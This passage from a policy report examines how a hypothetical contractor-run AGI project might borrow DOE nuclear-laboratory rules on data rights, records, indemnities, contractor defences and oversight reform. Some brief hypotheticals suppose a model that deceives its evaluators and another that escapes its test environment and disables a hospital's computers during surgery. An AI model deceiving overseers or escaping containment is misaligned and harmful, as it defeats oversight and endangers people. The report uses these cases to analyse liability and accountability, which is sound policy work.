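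The clause defines data as recorded information in any form, so Model Data appears to include weights, training logs and test results produced while building the model. It excludes information incidental to running the agreement, such as financial and management information. Partners have to settle in a separate agreement who gets which rights to the weights, prompts, outputs and test suites.

Protection can last up to five years from when the data were first produced, unless DOE authorises a different period. During that period the government and its contractors can use the data, but nobody may release them more widely without the participant's written permission, except for confidential evaluations. The clause relies on a law about joint research between laboratories and companies. That law lets an agency exempt the results from FOIA if they would have counted as trade secrets or confidential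 business information had a company supplied them.

After the protection expires, the government may use and publish the data as it likes. It may remove the markings earlier if the participant shares the data without requiring confidentiality or breaks the clause's limits on foreign access.

Companies might not contribute valuable data without such a promise. But five years is a long time in AI. If a test showed that a model had deceived its evaluators, the public might not learn of it until developers had replaced that model several times. Five years can also be too short, since a five-year-old model could still help someone make a weapon. The agency would then need another legal reason to keep the model secret, such as classification.

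### Records that nobody keeps

FOIA doesn't require an agency to create a record, so a requester gets nothing if nobody kept one. Forethought points out that government AI contracts often require "zero data retention", meaning that the provider keeps neither officials' prompts nor the model's outputs. This protects government secrets by keeping them off the company's servers, but unless the agency saves its own copy, an investigator can't reconstruct the exchange later.

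In the hypothetical AGI project, suppose the operator's researchers plan experiments using the parent company's commercial model, which runs on the parent's servers under a no-retention contract. One experiment goes badly wrong. The researchers say the model recommended it, but nobody can check because the text has been deleted. DOE's clause requires operators to maintain and retain records under federal rules, but it is unclear whether text that another company deletes within seconds would count as one of the operator's records.

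The agency could let the provider delete its copy and require the operator to save another on government computers. Forethought proposes logs of government AI use that would be federal records by law. For a contractor-run project, such a law would also have to cover the operator's use. Storing everything forever might be impractical if thousands of AI agents worked around the clock, so the agency could keep routine logs for a few years and keep logs from major training runs and incidents permanently.

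### Six kinds of AGI record

The project's records would probably fall into the classes below if its contract contained DOE's ownership clause. No court has ruled on such records, and the last column is a suggestion.

| Record | Probable owner | Main obstacle to release | Who could see it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Government | Classification | Cleared evaluators only, perhaps permanently |
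| Training logs | Government, though they may contain the parent company's secrets | The operator's claim of competitive harm | Cleared readers at once, the public once the methods are obsolete |
| Evaluation results | Government, but perhaps the operator if a subcontractor ran the tests | Details that would help an attacker | The public gets a summary promptly and the rest later |
| Staff messages | Government, except messages about personnel or legal advice and those to the parent company | Privacy, and the operator's ownership of the exceptions | Investigators at once, the public after some years |
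| Incident reports | Government, unless an employee raised the matter as a "concern" | Security details | The public gets a short version within weeks |
| The AI system's work logs | Government, if anyone saved them | Deletion and sheer volume | Cleared readers at once, the public gets selected logs later |

Two of DOE's exceptions would cause problems in an AGI project. The first is correspondence with corporate headquarters. At Los Alamos, these messages are mostly about running a company. In the AGI project, they could include discussion of whether to tell the agency about a flaw that also affects the parent's commercial model. The operator would probably own the messages that best revealed its conflict of interest.

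The exception for employee concerns would also make access depend on how somebody filed a warning. If an engineer reported a dangerous test result in the incident system, the government would own the report, but if a manager dismissed the result and the engineer complained through the employee-concerns programme, the operator could claim to own the complaint. The AGI contract could avoid both problems by giving the government ownership of every record about a model's safety or security, whichever file it is in, while leaving medical and personnel files with the operator.

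### What should stay secret

The case for secrecy is stronger for some of these records than for others. Publishing the weights would be irreversible and would give every hostile government the finished model. Detailed training logs could save a competitor months of failed experiments. A full evaluation report might contain the prompts that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen, and developers could train later models to pass the published tests. Staff might write less candidly if they expected their messages to be published, which would leave investigators with worse evidence.

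None of this justifies hiding that a test took place or that a model failed it. The agency could promptly publish the date and approximate size of each major training run, the required tests the operator had completed, and whether the model crossed a danger threshold. For each model it could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the weights that doesn't reveal them. An evaluator with access to the weights could later use the hash to confirm that an agency was using the same model the operator had tested.

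Officials could open other records after a specific event, such as the model's retirement or the repair of a flaw. They would also set a deadline, so that the operator couldn't keep the records closed by postponing the event. Records that still looked dangerous at the deadline would need a new written decision by a federal official to stay closed. While records remained closed, cleared staff from Congress and the inspector general's office could read the full versions.

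Delayed release only works if outsiders know what to ask for. The agency should therefore publish an index of the project's important records, including those it withholds, with each one's date, type, owner and expected release date. Where even a title would disclose a secret, the index could give a number and a general description. An index like this would have given Vistica much of what he wanted without releasing any of the reactor designs.

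## Indemnities and legal immunities

Good records help an injured person prove what went wrong at a contractor-run site, but they don't settle who pays. Under an indemnity, the operator is still liable and the government pays the bill. Under a legal immunity or defence, the operator owes nothing, so the injured person has to collect from someone else or go without. Federal contractors rely mainly on five protections:

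| Protection | Who pays the victim | Limit | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | DOE | About $16.6 billion per accident in the United States | Nuclear accidents arising from DOE contract work |
| Public Law 85-804 | The contractor, with the agency covering the cost | None in the law itself | Unusually hazardous defense work, if the agency agrees beforehand |
| SAFETY Act | The seller's insurer | The insurance the government requires | Terrorist attacks involving an approved technology |
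| *Yearsley* defence | Nobody, unless the government is liable | The contractor owes nothing | The contractor did what the government validly authorised |
| *Boyle* defence | Nobody, unless the government is liable | The contractor owes nothing | The government approved the design that caused the harm |

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), people generally argued from the start that commercial nuclear power would need limits on liability. Under the Act, operators of large commercial reactors carry private insurance and share further losses among themselves, while the government indemnifies the contractors of the Department of Energy (DOE). DOE's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains that this indemnity was optional until 1988, when Congress required it in every contract that involves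 a risk of a nuclear accident.

The indemnity covers subcontractors, suppliers and people with no connection to the contract. A 1957 Senate report gave the example of an aircraft company whose badly maintained plane crashes into a reactor. The indemnity also covers accidents that a contractor causes through gross negligence or willful misconduct.

The limit on the Department of Energy's indemnity has been $16,592,154,000 per nuclear accident in the United States since November 2023, according to the department's *Adjustment of Indemnification Amount for Inflation* (2023). The department must adjust this limit for inflation every five years. According to the American Nuclear Society, Congress raised the limit for accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion in 2024 and extended the indemnity authority to the end of 2065.

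This ceiling limits the total that courts can award victims, as well as what the government pays. If a court finds that claims may exceed it, the President has 90 days to send Congress a plan for compensating everyone in full. Congress has promised to take whatever action it considers necessary, but a future Congress would still have to vote for the money.

In return, victims get an easier route to payment. One federal court hears all the claims from an accident, and DOE can pay without waiting for Congress to appropriate funds. Liability normally depends on state law, but after an accident that causes substantial damage off the site, defendants must give up their main defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The indemnity doesn't cover acts of war, workers' compensation claims by employees doing the work, or damage to property used in the activity that caused the accident.

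Even a small release can be expensive. In May 2019 a subcontractor working for Triad, the operator of Los Alamos, accidentally broke open a sealed source of radioactive cesium at the University of Washington. At most 1.25 curies escaped, but more than 200 researchers and staff had to move out, and the incident cost about $150 million, roughly three years of Triad's fees.

### Public Law 85-804

An agency can use Public Law 85-804, a 1958 law, for dangerous work that isn't nuclear. It lets the President and certain agencies, including DOE, indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks" in work that supports national defense. The Secretary or a delegate decides whether to grant the indemnity for a specific project or programme.

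DOE's report to Congress describes this indemnity as excluding liability for gross negligence or willful misconduct. The standard clause it quotes has a narrower exclusion. If a contractor's senior officials act in bad faith, the contractor loses cover for the government's own claims against it and for damage to its property, but the exclusion doesn't remove cover for an injured outsider's claim.

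Public Law 85-804 protects contractors more directly than it protects victims. An injured person must first win against the contractor in an ordinary lawsuit, without Price-Anderson's special court procedures. If the agency never granted the indemnity and the contractor runs out of money, the victim may get nothing.

### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 because companies feared ruinous lawsuits if their security products failed to stop a terrorist attack. A company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to approve a product or service that helps prevent or respond to attacks. If victims of an attack later sue over the approved technology, the company owes no more than the amount of insurance the department required it to carry.

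The department can also certify a technology, a higher level of approval. Courts then presume that the company has the government contractor defence, and victims can overcome that presumption only by showing that the company deceived the department in its application. Unlike Price-Anderson, the SAFETY Act doesn't commit the government to pay anything, so victims bear any losses beyond the insurance.

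### Following the government's orders

In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor built dikes on the Missouri River for the government, and the work washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor wasn't liable for work the government had validly authorised. A contractor that exceeds its authority loses this defence.

Contractors had hoped that *Yearsley* would also spare them a trial. GEO Group, which runs immigration detention centers, tried to use it against detainees who accused the company of forced labor in a dispute over dollar-a-day work (Bloomberg Government, *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*). In February 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. A contractor that loses on this point before trial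 must therefore wait until the case ends to appeal. It can still use the defence, but doing so may take years of litigation, which gives it more reason to settle.

The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The government's contract had required that design. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer escapes liability for such a design if it meets three conditions:

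1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers in the specifications that it knew about and the government didn't.

The third condition matters because a supplier might otherwise keep quiet about a danger to avoid losing the contract. The Court also gave an example in which the defence would fail. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can add whatever safety features state law requires without breaking the contract. The manufacturer is therefore responsible for the design choices the government left to it.

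### What changed after a bombing in Afghanistan

In 2016 a Taliban operative employed by a subcontractor of Fluor set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The military knew of the bomber's past involvement with the Taliban when it approved him to work on the base. But the Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible, because it had left him unsupervised and let him check out tools he used to make the bomb.

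Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law, and the lower courts ruled against him because the case arose from combat. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026). The majority held that a contractor can't share the government's protection for conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised. Fluor had allegedly broken its instructions, so holding it liable wouldn't punish it for obeying the military.

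Hencely hasn't yet won damages, and Fluor plans to argue at trial that the military was to blame. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that the company might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about their decisions. A lawsuit over an AGI project could raise the same problem. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defense contractors would reconsider their prices and the risks they accept.

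The ruling is important for laboratory operators because the majority distinguished contracts for equipment, as in *Boyle*, from contracts for services, as at Bagram. An operating contract is mostly for services, so if a method the operator chose hurts someone, the case will often be closer to *Boyle*'s example of an air conditioner whose safety features were left to the contractor than to the helicopter in that case, whose design the government had approved.

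### One patient's claim

Suppose a model at the hypothetical AGI project escapes its test environment and disables a hospital's computers during surgery. The patient survives with permanent injuries and sues the operator for negligence.

The patient first has to prove that the operator took too little care and that this caused the injuries. The best evidence may be in classified logs or in messages that the operator owns. The government can ask the court to exclude state secrets, which can make a case impossible to prove.

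Next, the operator raises the *Yearsley* defence, which may succeed if a federal official had approved connecting the model to the internet and the operator did exactly that. If the project's rules required the operator to close the connection and it forgot, the claim can go ahead under *Hencely*.

A patient who wins in court may still not be paid, because the operator has few assets of its own and the patient might not be able to enforce the parent company's guarantee to the agency. The agency may reimburse the operator for the damages as a cost of the contract. DOE says in its Price-Anderson report that, without the indemnity, it might have to reimburse contractors this way for at least some damages from nuclear accidents.

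The patient can also sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which covers negligence by federal employees but not by contractors, so the patient has to show that an official was negligent. But the Act's discretionary-function exception bars claims based on officials' policy judgments, even bad ones. An official's decision to approve the internet connection after weighing the benefits for research against the risk of escape would probably fall within the exception. The patient would have a better case if a written rule had required the official to check a particular test first and the official had skipped it, because the rule left the official no discretion.

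The patient is worst off if an official knowingly approved a risky step and the operator followed the approval exactly. The operator can then invoke *Yearsley*, the government can invoke the discretionary-function exception, and nobody owes the patient anything unless Congress decides to pay.

Closer federal supervision can make compensation harder to get. An agency that approves more of the operator's decisions may prevent more accidents, but each approval can give the operator a defence. Specific rules would reduce the problem. For example, the agency could forbid officials to approve an internet connection before the model has passed a containment test. If an official ignored that rule, the government could be exposed to a claim.

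### Fines as a counterweight

When Congress made the nuclear indemnity compulsory in 1988, it also let DOE fine indemnified contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. The original maximum was $100,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counted separately. DOE raises the limit for inflation through rules such as *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023). Congress later authorised fines for breaking rules on classified information.

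At first, the safety fines didn't affect some of the most important operators. The 1988 law exempted seven named organisations, including the University of California, and DOE automatically cancelled fines on non-profit educational institutions. Congress ended both arrangements in 2005 and instead capped a non-profit contractor's fines at the total fee it was paid in the contract year of the violation. For an operator with Triad's fee, that cap would be about $50 million.

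In July 2007, after police found scanned weapons documents from Los Alamos in a former worker's home, DOE used its power to fine contractors over classified information. It proposed fines of $3 million for the University of California and $300,000 for LANS, which had succeeded the university as the laboratory's operator. The university's fine was more than a third of its recent annual fee for running the laboratory, while LANS's was less than half a percent of what it could earn in a year.

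The publicity may have mattered more than the money, especially to LANS. Fines also don't compensate anyone who was harmed, because they go to the government.

### Does an indemnity make operators careless?

The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021) told DOE that without an indemnity, its members would be "extremely reluctant" to take on even vital nuclear work. The group has an obvious interest in saying so, but the difficulty of getting insurance supports its claim. American Nuclear Insurers, believed to be the only US source of nuclear liability insurance, routinely refuses to cover DOE contractors because of the sites' old contamination and history of lawsuits. These refusals are better evidence than the contractors' warnings because the insurer gives up income when it turns customers away.

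In 1998 the insurer estimated that any policy would cover at most $200 million and cost $500,000 to $2 million a year. For 60 main contractors, the premiums would have totaled $30 million to $120 million a year, which the government would have reimbursed. The $200 million maximum was about 2 percent of the indemnity at the time.

Since then, the government has had few large claims to pay. Landowners near the Rocky Flats weapons plant settled for $375 million over alleged plutonium contamination. Thousands of people sued over radioactive emissions at Hanford, where a jury awarded about $545,000 to two of the six plaintiffs in a test trial. DOE concludes that paying claims has been cheaper than buying insurance. That is plausible, but one major accident could reverse the result, and a $200 million policy wouldn't have covered all of the Rocky Flats settlement.

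Critics object that someone who doesn't pay for accidents has less reason to prevent them. They also told DOE that the Act is a subsidy that hides the true cost of nuclear energy, and that its ceiling is too low, since the Fukushima accident will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. DOE replied that it must do nuclear work whatever the cost, because Congress has assigned it that mission. This is a fair answer for weapons laboratories, but it doesn't address whether the operators should bear some of the cost.

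DOE also argues that the indemnity improves safety, because indemnified contractors must follow DOE's rules and can face fines. But Congress could fine contractors without indemnifying them, so the fines are not a benefit of the indemnity. The better argument is that careful companies might be the first to refuse uninsured work, leaving DOE with operators who understand the risk less or have little to lose.

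Nobody has been able to test directly whether the indemnity makes operators careless, because DOE has had to indemnify all of them since 1988. Operators still risk their fees, their contracts and their reputations, and managers may face prosecution. But these penalties often depend little on the size of the harm. Under Price-Anderson, an operator pays no more in damages for a $10 billion accident than for a $10 million one.

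An indemnity could protect victims while leaving the operator with some of the cost. The government could pay all victims promptly, then recover a fixed amount from the operator if it had been grossly negligent. Companies might still accept the work if that amount were large enough to matter but too small to bankrupt their parent organisations.

### What would cover an AGI project today

Price-Anderson would cover the invented AGI project only in an unusual case. If the project's model were helping to run a DOE nuclear laboratory and caused a release of plutonium, the company that trained the model might count as another person liable for the accident. DOE would then cover the company's share of the liability too. An attack on a hospital network wouldn't be covered, however many people it harmed.

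Public Law 85-804 is the most promising existing protection for the operator. Under it, the agency could indemnify the operator without a new law if the project supported national defense. The standard clause covers only risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous, and that definition would be hard to write because "loss of control of a model" could mean anything from a model sending an unauthorised email to one copying itself onto thousands of computers. The agency would also have to decide whether to cover the operator's parent company if that company used the project's methods in a commercial model that later caused harm.

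In a current dispute, Cotter, a company that bought radioactive waste from another private company, wants the government to indemnify it because an Atomic Energy Commission contractor originally produced the waste. DOE says the connection is too weak. An AGI contract should therefore state when the government's cover ends.

The SAFETY Act might protect an AI system sold for detecting terrorist plots, but not a general research project. *Boyle* would be hard to use because no official can approve precise specifications for billions of learned weights, and the operator might be unable to warn about an ability it hadn't discovered. *Yearsley* would protect the operator when it carried out a valid order, but probably not when a model did something nobody had authorised.

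The agency's power to fine the operator would have gaps too. DOE's existing powers cover nuclear safety and classified information. Without a new law, the agency might have to rely on the contract to punish the operator for hiding a dangerous test result, unless the result was classified or the operator had broken some other law.

### Proposals for AI liability

Cristian Trout, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposed that governments indemnify AI developers and charge them fees based on risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate the risks. If they estimated that a project had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million a year. A safety measure that halved the risk would save the developer $50 million a year. This would reward prevention before anyone was hurt, but the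 experts might disagree greatly about the risk.

In a cost-reimbursed project, the incentive would disappear if the agency reimbursed the operator for the fee. To preserve the incentive, the contract would have to make the operator pay the fee from its own earnings, which are about $550 million a year.

Other proposals would shield developers without compensating victims. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would let a frontier developer avoid liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. An agreement with a federal agency that met certain conditions could satisfy the publication requirements, so an AGI operating contract might qualify. The federal RISE Act offered developers a safe harbour from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they train and evaluate their models, according to VentureBeat's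 *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, takes the opposite approach. Its model state law would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harms without requiring victims to prove negligence or a defect. It would also void contracts that force others to indemnify a developer, according to the institute's summary. A state probably couldn't use this rule to cancel an indemnity that Congress had authorised. In October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

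The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, backed by two Democrats and a Republican, could matter more because it combines liability with federal regulation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

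This rule seems to suit the injured patient's case, since nobody intended the model to attack a hospital. If the final law didn't require proof of negligence, the patient wouldn't need to reconstruct the training run to win. *Yearsley* would also be a weaker defence, because the government can hardly have ordered an action that nobody intended. The operator could still argue that officials had knowingly accepted the risk.

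For a contractor-run project, the law would have to specify whether the developer is the operator, its parent company or the agency. If only the operator were treated as the developer, a patient who sued might win against a company with no money to pay. Making the parent company liable as well would solve that, but the parent might refuse to take part without an indemnity.

The law would also need to limit what the operator could recover from the agency. If the agency reimbursed all the damages, the patient would get paid but the operator would have no added reason to be careful. If the operator had to pay the first $100 million itself, one serious accident could cost it almost a fifth of a year's fee.

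## Attempts to reform the nuclear weapons laboratories

Fees, fines and lawsuits put pressure on the operator. But since 1999, a series of official panels has traced much of the trouble at the weapons laboratories to the government, specifically the Department of Energy (DOE) and, since 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The panels mostly agreed about what was wrong but disagreed about where in the government the laboratories belong.

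### A new agency inside the old one

In March 1999, with the Wen Ho Lee case in the news, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine security at the laboratories. Former senator Warren Rudman led the 90-day inquiry. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) concluded that DOE embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst".

Rudman's panel mainly blamed DOE's structure. Congress had assembled the department in 1977 from more than 40 agencies and organisations, and many still worked much as they had before. Scores of officials claimed responsibility for security, but none had enough of it to make a difference. Reforms rarely outlasted the people who ordered them, because DOE had had nine secretaries in 22 years. The proposals of a 1990 security task force almost entirely disappeared two years later under a new administration.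 In 1996 a deputy secretary drew up another list of proposals, which DOE dropped after he left.

The panel suggested that Congress put the weapons work in either a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, like DARPA within the Defense Department, or a fully independent agency like NASA. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson thought his own reforms were enough and didn't want another "fiefdom", according to Time's *Report Explodes Over Nuke-Lab Bureaucrats*.

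The evidence for separating the laboratories from DOE was thin. Rudman's panel contrasted DOE's security record with those of NASA and DARPA, but neither agency runs nuclear weapons plants. An independent agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, had also run the laboratories until 1975, and the panel itself described their security record as already troubling when DOE took them over.

Congress chose the semi-autonomous agency, and NNSA opened in 2000. The panel had warned that reorganisation alone "almost certainly will not be sufficient", and it was soon proved right. When two hard drives went missing at Los Alamos that year, Rudman complained that DOE had done little of what his panel advised, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). A later commission on science and security still found "continuing management dysfunction" at DOE, according to the American Physical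 Society (APS).

Congress created NNSA because supervision of the laboratories was lax and confused. Within two years, the agency's managers had begun to lighten supervision. By February 2002, they were planning to simplify NNSA's requirements, streamline oversight and "rightsize" its federal staff (NNSA, 2002).

### Why the 2014 panel rejected semi-autonomy

In 2013, the year after the Y-12 break-in, another panel began work at Congress's request. Its leaders were Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had headed US Strategic Command. *Governance Panel to Congress* (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014) reported that by March 2014 Augustine was telling Congress that the "NNSA experiment" had failed.

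Two prepared statements, both titled *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel on the Governance of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, explained why the Department of Energy (DOE) stayed involved in the work of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which the law had said was separate. Mies (2016) argued that no Cabinet secretary could be expected to give up control of the weapons work, because it took more than 40 percent of DOE's budget, it could cause a disaster, and the secretary had to certify the state of the weapons to the President every year. Secretaries therefore kept their own staff involved, while NNSA built up a headquarters staff that did many of the same jobs. People at the sites couldn't easily tell who was responsible for a decision.

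The Augustine-Mies panel rejected full independence for NNSA. It wanted Congress to replace NNSA with an office firmly under the Energy Secretary, who would set policy. The office's director would serve for at least six years, carry out the policy and decide which risks to accept. The panel also wanted fewer audits and inspections, and fixed fees instead of award fees.

Augustine (2016) pointed to DOE's part in the nuclear negotiations with Iran as a reason to keep the laboratories under a Cabinet secretary. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, a physicist, could draw on experts from across the department's laboratories and speak with authority about what they told him. The head of a small independent agency might have had neither the same access to experts nor the same authority.

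Augustine's former company operated Sandia at the time and would have benefited from lighter supervision. That calls for caution about the panel's advice on audits, but it hardly affects the finding about duplicate staffs. A better objection is that one part of NNSA worked very well. Augustine called the performance of Naval Reactors, which develops nuclear propulsion for the Navy, "world class". A semi-autonomous agency can evidently contain a well-run organisation, so the structure can't explain all of NNSA's problems.

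Congress kept NNSA. Fifteen months after the panel finished, Augustine saw better coordination and information sharing but thought the fundamental problems remained. Mies had come to believe that Congress was naive to expect a lasting solution from a new agency without a change in DOE's culture.

### Calls for more trust

In 2015 a congressionally mandated commission reported on all 17 DOE laboratories. According to *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust Less Oversight*, by the watchdog group POGO, the commission found that distrust had become self-reinforcing. Contractors that expected punishment might hide emerging problems, and DOE then imposed milestones and spending limits that the laboratories found burdensome. The commission wanted DOE to set its programmes' goals and let the laboratories decide how to meet them.

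POGO said many of the commission's 36 recommendations would make "eyes-on, hands-off" oversight permanent. Federal staff at Y-12 had blamed that approach after the break-in.

The commission reviewed more than 50 earlier reports and found much the same criticism in all of them. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the reviewers weren't fully independent of each other. T. J. Glauthier, who co-chaired the commission, had also served on the Augustine-Mies panel, and later panels usually began by reading the earlier reports.

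Congress then had the National Academies and a partner organisation track whether NNSA carried out earlier proposals, rather than make new ones. According to the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), NNSA set up an office to estimate costs independently, issued a new directive on who does what at its sites, and revived several joint committees with its contractors. But its formal reform plan was a list of actions without baselines, so nobody could use it to tell whether the reforms had worked.

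After four and a half years of work, the reviewers concluded that relations between NNSA and its contractors were no longer "dysfunctional". The improvement was clearest among senior managers. Some laboratory scientists still couldn't tell whose approval they needed for particular tasks, and contractors' staff still expected to be blamed if anything went wrong.

NNSA made less progress on its rules. With its contractors' help, it listed 91 burdensome requirements, 33 of them about security. DOE or NNSA had imposed 72 percent of them, so officials could have changed most without asking Congress. They committed to reviewing 16. For more than a decade, the Kansas City weapons-parts plant had used outside standards instead of DOE's for its less hazardous work, apparently with success, but NNSA hadn't extended the practice to other sites. The National Academies found that contractors' own managers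 had created some of the paperwork, perhaps because they thought NNSA wanted it.

*Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Barela, Ho and colleagues, 2022), NNSA's review of itself, drew on more than 250 interviews and found that decisions about risk had moved from the sites to headquarters, the opposite of what the earlier panels had recommended. At least 40 percent of contractors' staff had less than five years' experience in nuclear weapons work. As the workload grew, federal managers added controls and gave more low-level technical instructions, while laboratory staff stepped back from their role as the government's experts.

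Barela and colleagues wanted field offices and operators to make more of the decisions. They also repeated the case against award fees and proposed extending contracts five years at a time. Leaders at all but one of the sites had told them that the parent organisations brought no substantial or lasting benefit. These leaders had an interest in the answer, since contract competitions put their jobs at risk. NNSA still pays award fees, and its purchasing officials gave the best argument for them, saying that the fees had greatly increased the number of companies willing to bid.

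The most practical reform in that review came from outside the weapons programme. Federal and laboratory staff at SLAC, a DOE physics laboratory in California, spent a year going through their contract in ten to twelve working groups. They removed certain DOE orders and let the laboratory use Stanford University's personnel system. Officials found that much of the benefit came from the process, because by the end both sides knew exactly what the contract required.

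### Does oversight really swing back and forth?

This history suggests a rough cycle in which a failure brings more rules, contractors complain of micromanagement, and officials loosen their oversight until something else goes wrong. The Y-12 break-in fits this pattern well, since it came two years after DOE promised contractors relief from burdensome requirements in 2010, but the rest of the record fits less neatly.

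| Period | Direction of oversight | Failures during or soon after |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Tighter, after investigations into DOE's compliance with environmental, safety and other laws | Lee copied classified files in 1993, 1994 and 1997 |
| 1999–2000 | Tighter, with new security orders and a new agency | Los Alamos lost track of two hard drives |
| 2002 | Looser, at least in NNSA's plans | False inventory in 2004, scanned documents in 2006 |
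| 2010 | Looser, under DOE's reform plan | Y-12 break-in in 2012 |
| After the break-in | Tighter on security | A drum from Los Alamos burst in 2014 |
| By 2022 | Tighter, as headquarters took over decisions | Growing cost overruns and delays |

Failures followed tighter oversight about as often as they followed looser oversight. The table can't show whether tighter oversight prevents failures, because nobody has measured how strong oversight was over these decades and the failures were of different kinds. Tighter security, for example, would probably not have stopped a technician from packing a drum with the wrong absorbent.

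Rules and supervision can also change in opposite directions, which the pendulum metaphor misses by combining them as oversight. Complaints about too many rules and too little oversight can therefore both be right. In 2012, the guards at Y-12 had plenty of rules, including one about which camera to use, but federal staff thought they weren't allowed to insist on a repair.

A better explanation is that adding a rule is easier than keeping people who can judge the work. An official who adds a rule after an accident has visibly responded to it, while one who removes a rule may get the blame for the next accident. When experts leave and budget cuts prevent agencies from replacing them, the remaining officials rely more on checking compliance. The rapid turnover of energy secretaries made this worse, since few stayed long enough to see a reform through. These conditions would produce the same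 complaints every few years even if oversight never swung.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The latest changes loosen oversight. In *Strengthening National Laboratory Efficiency and Mission Execution*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright (2025) let officials delegate approval of projects costing up to $300 million, rather than $50 million, and called for fewer independent reviews. Projects between $300 million and $1 billion that were going well would need reviews only at certain milestones, while those above $1 billion would keep all their reviews. Wright also ordered officials to remove contract terms on pay and benefits that the law didn't require, a change Barela and colleagues had favoured.

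In an independent review, experts from outside a project check its design, cost or schedule. Projects of $100 million or more currently also get peer reviews at least once a year during construction. Officials told GAO that these peer reviews would no longer be required for projects under $1 billion, because the reviews aren't tied to a particular milestone. In January 2026, 66 of the 80 active projects at the laboratories and weapons sites were below that limit.

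DOE's Office of Science argues that federal approval duplicated work, since laboratory directors were already reviewing the same documents, and that fewer reviews of successful projects would free experts to examine troubled ones. However, the office withheld approval authority from laboratory directors for eight projects under the new limit, for reasons including staff shortages, poor performance and nuclear hazards.

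GAO is concerned that DOE may get less reliable estimates and discover problems later. The Office of Science's history supports this concern. In 2008 GAO found that frequent peer reviews had contributed to the office's success in managing projects, and a year later it took the office off its High Risk List, a register of federal programmes especially vulnerable to waste and mismanagement. DOE's contract management had been on the list since 1990, and NNSA and DOE's cleanup office are still on it.

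The Office of Science concluded that the law lets a laboratory director approve the next stage of a construction project, but NNSA, part of the same department, concluded the opposite. Its lawyers advised that approving project milestones involves inherently governmental functions, so NNSA doesn't plan to let contractors' employees approve milestones for any of its 13 projects of $300 million or less. It does plan to cut reviews.

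DOE had set no goals for judging whether the changes worked. It has now agreed to compare streamlined projects with similar projects that get the usual reviews, and to finish by September 30, 2027. But officials have been choosing healthier projects for delegation, so the streamlined group may do better even if the reviews they skipped would have been useful.

In August 2026 DOE revised or cancelled dozens of the directives that govern daily work at its sites. Berkeley Lab (2026), a DOE laboratory in California, counted about 58, including 34 in its own contract. Another count put the total at 50. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), DOE promised to keep strong protections for workers, the public and the environment, and said the changes responded to more than three decades of outside recommendations.

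DOE is right that many reviewers wanted fewer and simpler rules. They also wanted clearer authority and more capable federal managers, which are harder to provide. GAO, one of the bodies DOE cited in its support, has spent those three decades criticising DOE's oversight of contractors as inadequate. It is too early to know whether safety has suffered, because sites are still adapting their procedures to the new directives. But DOE is making these cuts after losing many of its own overseers, and while the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has only one member.

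### What the overruns can and can't prove

NNSA's construction record was getting worse before the cuts took effect. GAO reported in February 2026 that the combined cost overrun on NNSA's major projects had risen from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025. Combined delays rose from nine years to 30, an average of almost two years for each of 16 projects.

Two Uranium Processing Facility buildings at Y-12 account for most of the overrun, but the other projects are still about $1 billion over budget and 18 years late in total. Seven of those have exceeded their original budgets by more than 20 percent, or are expected to.

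Wright's memorandum can't explain these figures, because he signed it only three months before the period they cover ended. The figures also don't show that the old reviews worked, since the projects ran over budget while those reviews were in force. NNSA analyzed the Uranium Processing Facility and concluded that officials learned of the problems late because oversight of the contractor was poor and the data were unreliable. More reviews wouldn't help much if reviewers relied on the same bad data.

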